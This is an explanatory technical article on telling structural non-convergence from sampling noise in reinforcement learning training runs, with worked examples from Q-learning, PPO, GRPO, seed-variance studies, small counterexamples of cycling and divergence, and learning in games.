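# Telling structural non-convergence from noise in reinforcement learning runs

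## What it means for a training run not to settle

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes the state of an environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. An untrained policy switches the heater on and off at random, so the temperature swings wildly. After many episodes, the policy settles into running the heater only when the temperature is too low.

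Many real runs never settle. The reward climbs and then drops, or it keeps swinging up and down, or repeats of the same experiment end with different results. The cause may be chance, because each update relies on a limited amount of experience and an unlucky batch can push the policy the wrong way. But some update rules would never converge even without noise. The two cases can produce the same plot, and it matters which one a researcher is looking at because more data reduces noise but doesn't stop a rule from cycling.

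### Values, gradients and the algorithms built on them

The quantity that training should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The Q-function adds the first action: Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, with the policy in charge from then on. Anyone who had the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the largest entry, and value-based methods rest on this fact. Q-learning, the classic among them, keeps an estimate of Q and after each step moves the entry Q(s, a) a little way towards

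r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The target contains the current estimates themselves, a circularity that helps some value-based methods to cycle or diverge with no noise at all. A deep Q-network (DQN) follows the same recipe with a neural network in place of the table.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, raising the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) minus the value of s, measures how much better or worse an action is than expected. The gradient is the average of the advantage times the gradient of the action's log-probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from a finite batch of experience. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017)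 describe this estimate in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and report that taking several gradient steps on one batch often changes the policy by a destructively large amount. Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits these changes using the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the agent collected the data. Once that ratio has moved in the favoured direction past a limit, typically 20%, the action stops contributing to the gradient.

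PPO normally trains a second network to estimate values. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, does without one. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of an answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

This removes the need for a critic network, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Suppose a group has eight answers, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, it gets about 2.6. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, regardless of how many questions are in the batch.

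These algorithms are used to train language models in two settings. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The second setting replaces the reward model with a check a computer can run, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model. That penalty and PPO's limit on the ratio are both *stabilisers*, settings or extra terms meant to keep training steady.

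### One update, with and without the noise

Write θ for all the parameters that training changes. Nearly every algorithm above then has the form

θ(next) = θ + α · ( g(θ) + ξ )

Here α is the learning rate. The term g(θ) is the *mean update*, the step the algorithm would take at θ if it averaged over infinitely many samples, and ξ is *sampling noise*, the error that comes from using a finite batch. Chen and Maguluri (2026) make the same split in their survey, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, and call the two parts "noiseless update" and "effective noise". For PPO, it is simplest to treat a whole round of collecting data and optimising as one update. If the optimiser uses momentum, θ also has to include the stored momentum. In GRPO, adding more questions per batch shrinks ξ without changing g. Adding more answers per question also shrinks ξ, but it changes g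 slightly because it affects the standard deviation in the denominator.

*Structural non-convergence* means that the parameters still fail to settle when we repeat the update with ξ set to zero and everything else unchanged.

Under a constant learning rate, the parameters nearly always keep moving, so continued movement alone cannot define a failure to settle. Chen and Maguluri's survey treats the most favourable case, in which the mean update brings any two starting points closer together at every step. For a constant learning rate α, their bound on the mean squared error has one part that shrinks geometrically with the number of steps and another that does not shrink and is proportional to α. A healthy run therefore ends with its parameters fluctuating around the right answer. Halving the learning rate halves the lasting part of the bound, and only a learning rate that falls towards zero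 in a suitable way removes it.

Even averaging away the noise may not make a run settle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the standard result that, for a small enough step size, the whole noisy path follows the solution of a differential equation, dθ/dt = g(θ). *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) proves that iterates which stay bounded converge to a bounded invariant set of that equation, meaning a region that solutions never leave. That set can be a single point or a closed loop, so small steps and long training do not guarantee that a run converges to a point.

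The noise-free dynamics can end in several ways:

- One stable point attracts every start, and all runs agree apart from the cloud.
- Multiple attractors exist, and the starting point decides which one a run reaches.
- The parameters approach a closed loop and repeat it, which is a *limit cycle*.
- Parameters or value estimates grow without bound, which is *divergence*.
- The parameters drift slowly, because the mean update stays small but never vanishes, for instance along a nearly flat direction of the objective.

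Multiple attractors are easy to mistake for structural non-convergence. Each noise-free run settles, but repeated runs that start in different basins will settle in different places, however much data each update uses. Slow drift is also hard to classify, because a finite run often cannot show whether a drifting policy will settle in another million steps or never.

### Where chance enters

A *seed* is the number that starts a run's random number generators. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and the actions the agent samples. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) gave each source of randomness its own generator for a DQN that learns the Atari game Breakout. They also switched the graphics processor to deterministic arithmetic, and repeated runs then produced identical weights. Next, they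 varied one source at a time across five runs of 20 million steps.

| What differed between the five runs | Spread of the final score (standard deviation / mean) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Choice of stored experience for each update | 6.7% |
| Rounding in the processor's arithmetic | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 16.9% |
| Randomness in the game itself | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 43.6% |

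Five runs per row are too few to trust the order of the rows. Even the gap between initial weights and arithmetic was significant only at the 10% level, and the agents in the randomised game scored far lower on average, which inflates their percentage. The arithmetic row is still remarkable because nothing in the algorithm differed between those runs. Rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change a single action, but from then on the agents saw different experience and their behaviour diverged. In a similar contrast from robotics, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated flying robot to hover with PPO. Five runs with the same seed produced identical parameters, while five different seeds gave final returns with a spread of about 7%.

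Sorting the sources of randomness by when they act helps with diagnosis. Initialisation and data order influence a run from the start. Sampling noise enters at every update, through random actions, random environments and small batches. Non-deterministic arithmetic also acts throughout, and a fixed seed does not control it. *Evaluation noise* is random error in the score of one fixed policy and does not affect the parameters. Lambert reports that during the development of Olmo 3, an open language model, the team scored each of 14 models three times. The typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on the broad knowledge test MMLU. A one-point drop between two checkpoints could therefore be noise on GPQA but a meaningful change on MMLU. Averaging repeated tests of the same checkpoint reduces this error as far as the budget allows, but does not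 reduce the spread between training runs.

Fixing the seed makes the noise repeat, which can be mistaken for removing it. In the Breakout experiment, the five fully deterministic runs produced identical curves, and that curve was more jagged than the others, although each point averaged 100 episodes from the same 100 starting positions. Part of the contrast is an artefact, since the other curves average five different agents and the deterministic curve does not. But the jaggedness is real, and it comes from a policy whose score reacts sharply to small changes in the weights. A deterministic rerun cannot show whether the mean update or the frozen noise caused those changes, because it still includes the noise term ξ.

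### When it is not noise

When a failure persists without noise, the objective may be at fault, either because the reward is wrong or because the game has no stable solution. This is only one of three possible explanations.

The objective may indeed have nothing to settle on, as when people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the objective may be sound and the algorithm a poor way to pursue it. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO with and without its limit on seven simulated robot tasks, three seeds each, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With the limit at 20% the average was 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, because on one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, training left the policy far worse than the random one it began with. The rewards were the same in both conditions, so the reward cannot be what made the difference. (The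 comparison does not separate g from ξ. Oversized steps could do harm through either.)

The last possibility is that the program does not implement the algorithm as written. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges or diverges. Haridevan and colleagues measured one such fault in a common method of linking a robot simulator to a learning program. Messages between the two arrived with variable delays, so the simulator applied actions after the situations they were meant for had passed. A similar fault in language models is *training-inference mismatch*, where the software that generates text and the software that trains on it assign different probabilities to the same words under the same weights. Such faults change the mean update, so averaging or changing the seed does not remove them,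 and from the outside they look just like a flaw in the objective. According to Lambert, a rough sign of a badly broken set-up is a drop of 10 to 20 points on tests that training normally barely affects, such as MMLU.

### A point that turns

A small model shows how poorly visual inspection can distinguish structural non-convergence from noise. The model tracks a point in the plane, with the origin as the correct answer. Each step rotates the point about the origin by a fixed angle, multiplies its distance from the origin by a factor r, and adds an independent random kick of standard deviation s to each coordinate. The rotation and scaling represent the mean update, and the kick represents the sampling noise.

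With r below 1 and no kicks, the point spirals in to the origin and stays there. With kicks it reaches a balance. If v is the long-run variance of one coordinate, a step turns v into r²v + s², and the two must be equal, so

standard deviation of each coordinate = s / √(1 − r²).

Now let r = 0.99 and the angle be 6 degrees. The square root is 0.141, so the spread is about seven times s. A plot of one coordinate against time shows a wave of about that size that repeats roughly every 60 steps, the time a full turn takes. The wave is regular enough that its correlation with itself one turn later is 0.55. The system is stable, and the swing would halve every 69 steps and die out if the kicks stopped, but most people would call the wave a cycle. It is a *noise-sustained cycle*. Its height is proportional to s, which is why a change of batch size can serve as a test.

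With r = 1.01 the plot may look much the same for a while, but the cause is different: any displacement from the origin doubles about every 70 steps, even without noise. In this bare model the displacement grows forever, so the point diverges. If a stabiliser or natural bound pulls the point back once it is far out, the result is a limit cycle whose size depends on the bound and hardly at all on s.

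Noise can sustain oscillations around a stable point, an effect ecologists knew long before machine learning researchers did. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (2026) traces it to work by Bartlett and by Nisbet and Gurney on animal populations, and describes a stable spiral point as a narrow-band filter that selects its own frequency from noise with no dominant frequency. The same effect occurs in learning algorithms. In *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) studied a reinforcement learning rule for repeated games that, without noise, converges to a Nash point, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. When the players had only limited information about their opponents' strategies, the same rule produced sustained oscillations around that point. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) also reports lasting cycles at settings where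 noise-free learning converges.

The distinction is hard to apply when r is close to 1. *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise* (2008) finds that near the transition, noise-driven swings can become as large as the main dynamics, even in very large systems where the noise is slight. In the toy model, the typical displacement per coordinate after 500 steps from the origin is 18s for r = 0.999 and 29s for r = 1.001. Single runs vary by far more than that difference, so a run of that length will not show which system is stable.

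The factor r depends on the learning rate as well as the problem. Tripling the learning rate in the stable system with r = 0.99 makes each noise-free step three times as long in the same direction. This raises r to about 1.003, so the system spirals outwards even without noise. A smaller learning rate makes it settle again because the original mean update pulls inwards as well as sideways. If the pull were purely sideways, every step would land slightly further out than the last, and a smaller learning rate would only slow the spiral.

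## Proofs that value-based learning can cycle or diverge without noise

In a problem small enough to solve by hand, one can write down the mean update exactly and follow it step by step. Such an example proves that a failure can happen without noise, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in larger systems.

### Three problems that differ only in where the rewards fall

In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) built three such problems with the same layout. Each episode starts in state A. The agent goes either left through B and then D, or right through C and then E, and the episode ends. In all three problems, going right earns 2 in total and going left earns 0. Only the placement of the rewards along each path differs.

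The agent can store only three values for the five states. One is for A, b is shared by B and E, and c is shared by C and D. This is *state aggregation*, the simplest form of function approximation. Each shared number gives a state on the left path the same estimated value as one on the right.

The algorithm is approximate policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. In the evaluation step it fits the values to the true returns of the current policy, minimising the squared error weighted by how often that policy visits each state. In the greedy step it compares b, the estimate for the state that left leads to, with c, the estimate for the state that right leads to, and from then on always takes the direction with the larger one. (No reward falls on the step out of A, so b and c are all it needs.)

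Let p be the probability that the current policy goes right. It visits B with probability 1 − p and E with probability p, and likewise D and C. The best fit for a joint number is then the average weighted by visits:

b = (1 − p) · v(B) + p · v(E)

c = (1 − p) · v(D) + p · v(C)

where v is the true return from each state onwards. The table gives the rewards that the agent collects on leaving each state, and the fitted values that follow from them.

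| Problem | Rewards on leaving B, D | Rewards on leaving C, E | b (left) | c (right) | c − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1, +1 | −1, +3 | 3p | 1 + p | 1 − 2p |
| Two end states | +1, −1 | +3, −1 | −p | 3p − 1 | 4p − 1 |
| Worst case | +1, −1 | −1, +3 | 3p | 3p − 1 | −1 |

The last column is the apparent advantage of going right. The real advantage is 2 in every row.

If the policy in the oscillating problem always goes left (p = 0), the fit gives b = 0, which is correct for B, and c = 1, which is correct for D. But c is also the estimate for C, so going right looks better than going left by 1, and the greedy step switches to p = 1. The new fit gives b = 3, which is correct for E, and c = 2, which is correct for C. Going left now looks better by 1, so the policy switches back, and it alternates forever. If p starts between 0 and 1, the first greedy step goes to p = 1 when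 p is below 1/2 and to p = 0 when p is above 1/2, and the same alternation follows.

In the problem with two end states, a policy that always goes left gets b = 0 and c = −1, so it stays left. A policy that always goes right gets b = −1 and c = 2, so it stays right. Starting from a mixed policy, the first greedy step goes left for p up to 1/4 and right otherwise, and the policy doesn't change after that.

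In the worst of the three cases, the fitted values are 0 for left and −1 for right when p = 0, and 3 for left and 2 for right when p = 1. Left's value is higher by exactly 1 whatever the starting policy, so a single round of evaluation and improvement produces the inferior policy, even if the agent started out always going right. The agent can represent the better policy, and its estimates are exact in every state it visits under that policy, but the greedy step still switches away from it.

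Young and Sutton attribute all three behaviours to one mismatch. The value estimate is accurate in the states the current policy visits, but the greedy step relies on states the policy rarely or never visits, where the estimate can be nearly anything. The weighted error falls to exactly zero each time the algorithm evaluates one of the two deterministic policies, so monitoring the value loss would not reveal that the policy is oscillating or sitting at the wrong end state. Older performance guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the error is small in every state, which a fit weighted by visits does not ensure.

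More exploration sometimes helps where extra data cannot. Suppose the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, and evaluates the policy it actually follows. In the problem with two end states, an agent whose greedy action is left then has p = ε/2, and the bad end state disappears once p exceeds 1/4, which requires more than half of all actions to be random. In the worst case, the apparent advantage is −1 at every p, so no amount of exploration changes the answer. Giving each state its own entry would fix all three problems if the agent explored enough to visit both paths.

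### What a seed sweep would show

A researcher who knows none of this might run each problem with many seeds, with p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each seed.

In the oscillating problem, every run jumps between returns of 0 and 2, but averaging over seeds hides this. At any iteration, half of the runs go right and half go left, so the mean return is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and the averaged learning curve is flat. It looks like the curve of a converged algorithm with a wide error band. Scoring each run only at every second iteration would hide the oscillation even in the individual curves.

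With two end states, a quarter of the seeds finish at 0 and three quarters at 2, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. In a results table, these multiple attractors look like ordinary seed variance, but no run scores near 1.5. A small sweep can also miss the end state at 0. In about 24% of sweeps with five seeds, all five runs would finish at 2 and there would be no variance. The same would happen in every sweep where the initial policy always starts near p = 1/2, as it tends to when the initial weights are close to zero, because all the seeds then begin in the same basin.

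In the worst case, every seed returns 0, so the standard deviation across seeds is 0 even though every run is wrong. A researcher could detect the failure only by knowing from another source that a return of 2 is possible, or by running a different algorithm that reaches it.

One such algorithm is the Monte Carlo policy gradient, which uses the actual returns of complete episodes in place of fitted values. In all three problems the expected return is 2p, so the mean update always pushes the policy towards going right. Young and Sutton note that this method, with a suitably shrinking step size, cannot cycle or be driven away from the best policy it can represent, although it can get stuck at a local optimum. Its gradient estimates are noisier, so replacing fitted values with raw returns may remove a structural fault but add sampling noise.

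### Smaller steps, softer policies and chattering

Young and Sutton tested whether the trouble persists when the policy changes gradually instead of switching to its opposite in a single step. They ran three incremental algorithms 30 times on each problem, with a step size of 0.05 and random initial parameters. One was Q-learning. The other two were *actor-critic* methods, which gradually adjust a policy (the actor) using fitted values (the critic). One critic learned from complete returns, and the other from targets that contain its own estimates.

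Q-learning kept oscillating in the oscillating problem, but both actor-critic methods settled at a policy that mixes left and right so that the two estimates are about equal. They settled because the apparent advantage of right, 1 − 2p (last column of the table), is positive below p = 1/2 and negative above it, so a policy that changes gradually moves towards p = 1/2 from either side. By the same formulas, its return there is 1, half of what is available, although the learning curve would look healthy.

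Gradual learning changed little on the other two problems. In the problem with two end states, all three algorithms found both, though some runs of the actor-critic with self-referring targets appeared to reach neither. In the worst-case problem, all three ended at the inferior policy. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, then dropped suddenly as its value estimates became more accurate. On a plot, this drop would look like a collapse caused by an unlucky batch.

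Earlier work by De Farias and Van Roy, and by Perkins and Pendrith, explains why Q-learning and the actor-critic methods behave differently in the oscillating problem. A greedy policy changes abruptly when two value estimates cross, so the algorithm may have no fixed point. If the policy varies continuously with the estimates, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique, good or attracting.

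The three problems fit a geometric picture due to Dimitri Bertsekas, who has argued that policy oscillation is common across this class of methods. The parameter space is divided into *greedy regions*, one for each policy, so that all parameters in a region lead to the same greedy choice. Here the line b = c separates the region where the agent goes left from the region where it goes right. While the agent follows a policy, learning pulls the parameters towards that policy's fitted values, so whether the policy lasts depends on which region those values lie in.

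In the oscillating problem, the right-going policy pulls (b, c) towards (3, 2), in the left region, while the left-going policy pulls them towards (0, 1), in the right region. Each policy therefore moves the parameters towards a point where it would no longer be the greedy choice. With two end states, each policy's target is in its own region: (−1, 2) for right and (0, −1) for left. In the worst case, both targets are in the left region.

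With small steps, the oscillating problem produces *chattering*. Suppose the agent follows its greedy policy and, after each episode, moves b and c a fraction α of the way towards the returns it observed. Nothing in this process is random. With α = 0.1, the parameters soon reach the line b = c and then jump across it at every episode, with b between about 1.42 and 1.58 and c between about 1.47 and 1.53. With α = 0.01, the jumps are about a tenth as large. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero on a suitable schedule, b and c both converge to 1.5, but the greedy policy keeps switching between left and right, and its return keeps alternating between 0 and 2.

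Chattering can make a run look converged if it is judged by its parameters. The weights stop moving and the value estimates are steady to two decimal places, but two neighbouring checkpoints can score 0 and 2. This difference is easy to mistake for evaluation noise, although repeated tests of one checkpoint would give the same score every time.

Geoffrey Gordon first observed this behaviour in 1996 in SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best available one. He later proved that the weights of the basic version still converge to a bounded region. Young and Sutton point out that this proof doesn't establish how good the policies in that region are, and their worst case shows that even an algorithm that converges completely can end up with the worst policy.

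### Growth without bound

Everything so far stays within fixed limits. For value estimates to run off to infinity, three ingredients usually have to come together, and Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination the *deadly triad*:

- *bootstrapping*, meaning that the targets contain the current estimates
- function approximation
- *off-policy data*, meaning that the experience does not come from the policy under evaluation.

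*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives the mean update for the linear case, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of known features. The mean update is the average, over the data, of a product: the gap between target and estimate times the features of the entry being updated. The best-known small example of divergence, which goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in the 1990s, has one feature and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as θ and that of state 2 as 2θ. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

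From either state the next state is 2, so the target is always 0.9 · 2θ = 1.8θ.

- In state 1 the estimate is θ and the gap is 0.8θ. The feature is 1, so the update adds 0.8αθ.
- In state 2 the estimate is 2θ and the gap is −0.2θ. The feature is 2, so the update adds −0.4αθ.

If a share q of the data comes from state 1, the mean update is

g(θ) = 0.8qθ − 0.4(1 − q)θ = (1.2q − 0.4) · θ

With equal amounts of data from both states, g(θ) = 0.2θ. Each step multiplies θ by 1 + 0.2α, so at α = 0.1 the estimates double every 35 steps, even though there has been no reward. Raising θ to close the gap in state 1 raises the target by 1.8 times as much, so the estimate never catches up. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, with the estimates doubling about every 350 steps at α = 0.01.

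Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the divergence. If the targets are actual returns, which are zero, every update shrinks θ. If the two states have separate table entries, the value of state 2 decays on its own and the value of state 1 follows. If the data come from an agent that follows the chain, nearly all of them come from state 2, so q is close to 0 and θ shrinks. θ converges when q is below 1/3 and diverges when q is above it, so two groups running identical code on slightly different data mixtures could see opposite outcomes.

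This failure is hard to miss in a seed sweep because every seed with a non-zero start diverges, differing only in sign and timing.

Divergence can also come from a step that is too large. Lee and Lim give a case with a single state whose feature is 10, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. Each update multiplies θ by −4. The mean update points towards the answer, but the step overshoots it so far that the next error is larger. The multiplier is 1 − 10α, so any learning rate below 0.2 makes the same problem converge. This failure and the two-state example are both structural, but lowering the learning rate fixes only this one. The error also changes sign at every step here, whereas in the two-state example it grows steadily in one direction.

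### When linear Q-learning stays bounded

With a particular exploration rule, the weights of unmodified Q-learning with linear function approximation eventually stay below a fixed bound instead of diverging in this way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) credits Meyn with the first proof of this, in 2024, and proves how fast the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level. For about three decades, researchers had widely believed that the algorithm could diverge, largely because of a counterexample that Baird published in 1995.

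The exploration rule has the agent pick an action uniformly at random with probability ε in each state s, and otherwise pick action a with probability proportional to exp(κ · Q(s, a)). The factor κ sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with high estimates. It equals a constant κ₀ while the length of the weight vector is below 1, and κ₀ divided by that length otherwise. Once the length reaches 1, the agent's preferences therefore depend on the direction of the weight vector but not its length.

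The theorem of Liu and colleagues then requires the following:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1.
- Under uniformly random actions, the agent can get from every state to every other, and its visits follow no fixed period.
- The learning rate at step t is α / (t + t₀) raised to a power that is above 0.5 and at most 1, where the power applies to t + t₀ only.
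- ε is positive but sufficiently small, while κ₀ and t₀ are sufficiently large.

Under these conditions, after some time, the expected squared norm of the weight vector is at most a constant plus a term that shrinks to zero. The constant depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature. The proof doesn't require a target network, a replay buffer, weight regularization or weight clipping.

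This does not contradict the two-state example, where the data mixture is fixed and does not depend on the agent's behaviour. A small ε and a large κ₀ keep the agent's behaviour close to the greedy policy that its own targets assume, which removes much of the destabilising effect of off-policy learning. An agent that learns from a fixed log of someone else's behaviour lacks this protection.

A bounded run can still cycle or chatter forever, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bounded set is close to the correct values. The same paper proves that Q-learning with a full table converges to the optimal values under a similar exploration rule.

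*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) strengthens the result from an average over runs to individual runs. With probability one, the distance between the weights and a fixed ball around zero shrinks to zero. The general theorem uses a learning rate proportional to 1/(t + 3)^p, where 2/3 < p ≤ 1. A second theorem, with a slightly different schedule, gives a bound on the distance that holds at all times simultaneously with high probability. The paper also describes the feedback loop that the exploration rule interrupts. As approximation errors make the weights grow, an ordinary rule becomes greedier and exploits those errors, which drives the weights up further.

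The same paper also gives an example of the opposite case, where the noise-free process converges but the noisy one is unbounded. At step n, a quantity z shrinks by the small fraction (n + 1)^(−3/4). Then, with probability 1/(n + 1), it jumps up by (n + 1)^(1/4). Averaged over the jumps, the process converges to 1. An actual run is unbounded because infinitely many jumps occur and they keep getting taller, even as they become rarer. Around step 10,000, a jump has a height of 10 and takes roughly a thousand steps to fade. A plot would show long calm stretches and occasional spikes that grow over time, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of an unstable update rule. Liu and colleagues exclude this behaviour by requiring that no single change exceed a fixed multiple of the step size times (z + 1), a condition that linear Q-learning meets.

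### When a test for instability is too strict

Convergence proofs often work by ruling out the worst-case sequence of events. An algorithm's failure to pass such a test is weaker evidence of non-convergence than it seems, as the second recent correction shows.

Lee and Lim study the mean update of linear Q-learning as a system that switches between linear rules. Each greedy policy has its own matrix, which multiplies the current error in the weights. The matrix that applies changes with the estimates and can also be a mixture of several policies' matrices. Their test uses the *joint spectral radius*, the largest long-run growth factor per step that multiplying these matrices in any order can produce. If it is below 1, the mean update has exactly one resting point and converges to it exponentially from every start. The theorem assumes a finite problem with a discount factor between 0 and 1,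 linearly independent features, a constant step size, and a fixed data distribution that gives every state-action pair a positive probability.

A value above 1 means only that some order of switching would fail to converge, and the algorithm may never produce that order. The paper gives an example with one state, two actions and no rewards. The features of the actions are 1 and −2, both γ and the step size are 0.9, and 90% of the data come from action 1. The mean update is

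- θ → 0.397θ when θ is positive or zero, because action 1 then has the larger estimate
- θ → −1.304θ when θ is negative, because action 2 then has the larger estimate.

Repeating the second rule would make θ grow without bound, so the joint spectral radius is 1.304. But the second rule can never apply twice in a row, because it turns a negative θ into a positive one. The first rule then applies at every later step and shrinks θ toward zero. Starting from θ = −1, the sequence runs 1.304, 0.518, 0.206 and so on. The system converges from every starting point even though it fails the worst-case test.

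Closely related algorithms can also differ in whether they converge. Projected value iteration has the same fixed points as linear Q-learning, but it refits the weights completely to each new set of targets, where Q-learning takes a small step. In another of Lee and Lim's examples, this complete refit multiplies the error by about −4 each time and diverges, while the mean update of Q-learning reaches the solution in a single step. In the single-state example with a feature of 10, projected value iteration converges and Q-learning diverges. A proof of instability therefore applies only to a particular update rule, step size and data distribution, and any variant needs its own calculation.

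### Deep networks

None of the theorems above covers the neural networks that most practitioners use. A large enough network can in principle give every state its own value, which would remove the forced sharing behind the three small problems. Young and Sutton therefore tested deep Q-networks of two sizes on versions of their problems, with 30 runs each. The network received a single number as input, and each state had its own interval of numbers, so no two states shared an input. But a network with two hidden units can divide the input range into only about three flat pieces. It could fit either path exactly, but because of the order of the intervals, fitting one path forced the wrong values onto the other. A network with four hidden units could fit all the states.

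| Problem | Four hidden units | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | Good policy | Persistent policy oscillation and lower return |
| Two end states | Good policy | Many runs first approached the inferior policy; all later reached the better one |
| Worst case | Good policy, but very slowly | Usually the inferior policy; 7 of 30 runs oscillated instead |

The larger network solved all three problems under the same training method, which suggests that the smaller network failed because it lacked capacity. Some of the smaller network's trouble may come from tuning, though, because the researchers chose the step size for the four-unit network on the worst-case problem and reused it everywhere else. The result for two end states is also less clear-cut than the theory, since a sweep that stopped early would have shown two groups of seeds and a longer one only a single group. Young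 and Sutton could not say whether deep Q-networks generally escape such inferior end states or did so only in their set-up.

Standard additions to deep Q-learning do not obviously change where a run can converge. Once the weights stop changing, a target network (a delayed copy of the weights used to compute the targets) is identical to the current network, and a buffer of recent experience fills with the current policy's behaviour. These additions can change whether and how fast a run reaches the inferior end state, but that end state can still exist when they are used.

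Success on the usual benchmarks is less reassuring than it seems, because the agents are large relative to the games. The Atari games that made deep Q-learning famous occupy 2 to 4 kilobytes each, while agents in 2018 already had more than a million parameters, or over 4,000 kilobytes. Young and Sutton argue that agents in richer environments will be small relative to their surroundings, which is when the forced trade-offs return. Even an oversized network never finishes fitting its values before the policy changes again, so its estimates for rarely visited states depend on how it generalises. Frequent changes of the greedy action in a large network, known as *policy churn*, are compatible with this mechanism but do not establish it, because noisy updates can also change the greedy action when two actions have similar estimated values.

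## Proofs that games and cyclic preferences make learning rotate

Policy-gradient methods escape the faults of fitted values because their mean update is the gradient of one quantity, the expected return. Exact gradient ascent on one fixed, smooth objective cannot cycle. Call the objective F, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. A step with learning rate α then satisfies

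F(new) ≥ F(old) + α · (1 − αL/2) · |∇F|²

As long as α is below 2/L, every step that moves the parameters also raises F. The parameters therefore cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier point would require F to fall back to its earlier value. If F is also bounded above, the gains must shrink and the gradient goes to zero. The parameters may still drift forever without cycling, as the log-probabilities of a policy do while its best action approaches probability 1.

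Practical reinforcement learning breaks each premise somewhere:

- The update must be the gradient of F. Q-learning's is not, because it treats the target as a constant although the target moves with the estimates.
- F must be smooth, which rules out the sudden switches of a greedy policy.
- The steps must be small, which PPO's limit on the probability ratio only partly ensures.
- The gradient must be exact. Finite batches add noise.
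- F must stay the same throughout. It changes when an opponent learns too, or when the current model supplies the data for its own next round of training.

Breaking a premise removes the guarantee but does not by itself create a cycle. The proofs in this section concern the last premise. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the usual mistake, which is to treat the other agents as part of the environment while they are all learning. Treating them this way is correct while they are frozen.

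### Why a game can turn

The *Jacobian*, the matrix that records how each component of the mean update changes with each parameter, distinguishes the two situations. When the mean update is the gradient of F, the Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, and near a resting point any displacement then splits into separate directions that each grow or shrink independently. Complex eigenvalues mean rotation, where a displacement in one direction produces movement in another.

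In a game, each player follows the gradient of its own loss, and the combined update need not be the gradient of any single function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part (one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped). If the antisymmetric part is zero, the game is a *potential game*, and learning amounts to gradient descent on a single function. A game whose symmetric part is zero is called a *Hamiltonian game*, after the equations for physical systems that conserve energy.

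A small example has two players with one parameter each. One controls x and wants xy to be small, and the other controls y and wants xy to be large. At the origin, neither player gains by changing only its own parameter, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. The mean update at (x, y) is (−y, x), which is at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). With infinitely small steps, x² + y² therefore never changes, and the players circle the origin forever unless they start there.

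With a nonzero learning rate α, the players spiral slowly outwards because each update is perpendicular to their displacement from the origin. Each step multiplies their distance from the origin by √(1 + α²). At α = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. At α = 0.01, a turn takes 628 steps and increases it by 3%.

A small penalty on each player, c/2 times its own parameter squared, adds a symmetric part that pulls inwards. The players then converge if the learning rate α is below 2c/(1 + c²), which is 0.198 for c = 0.1. When the inward pull is weak, the learning rate has to be very small. Letcher and colleagues give this as a reason why training in games can be impractically slow even when it converges.

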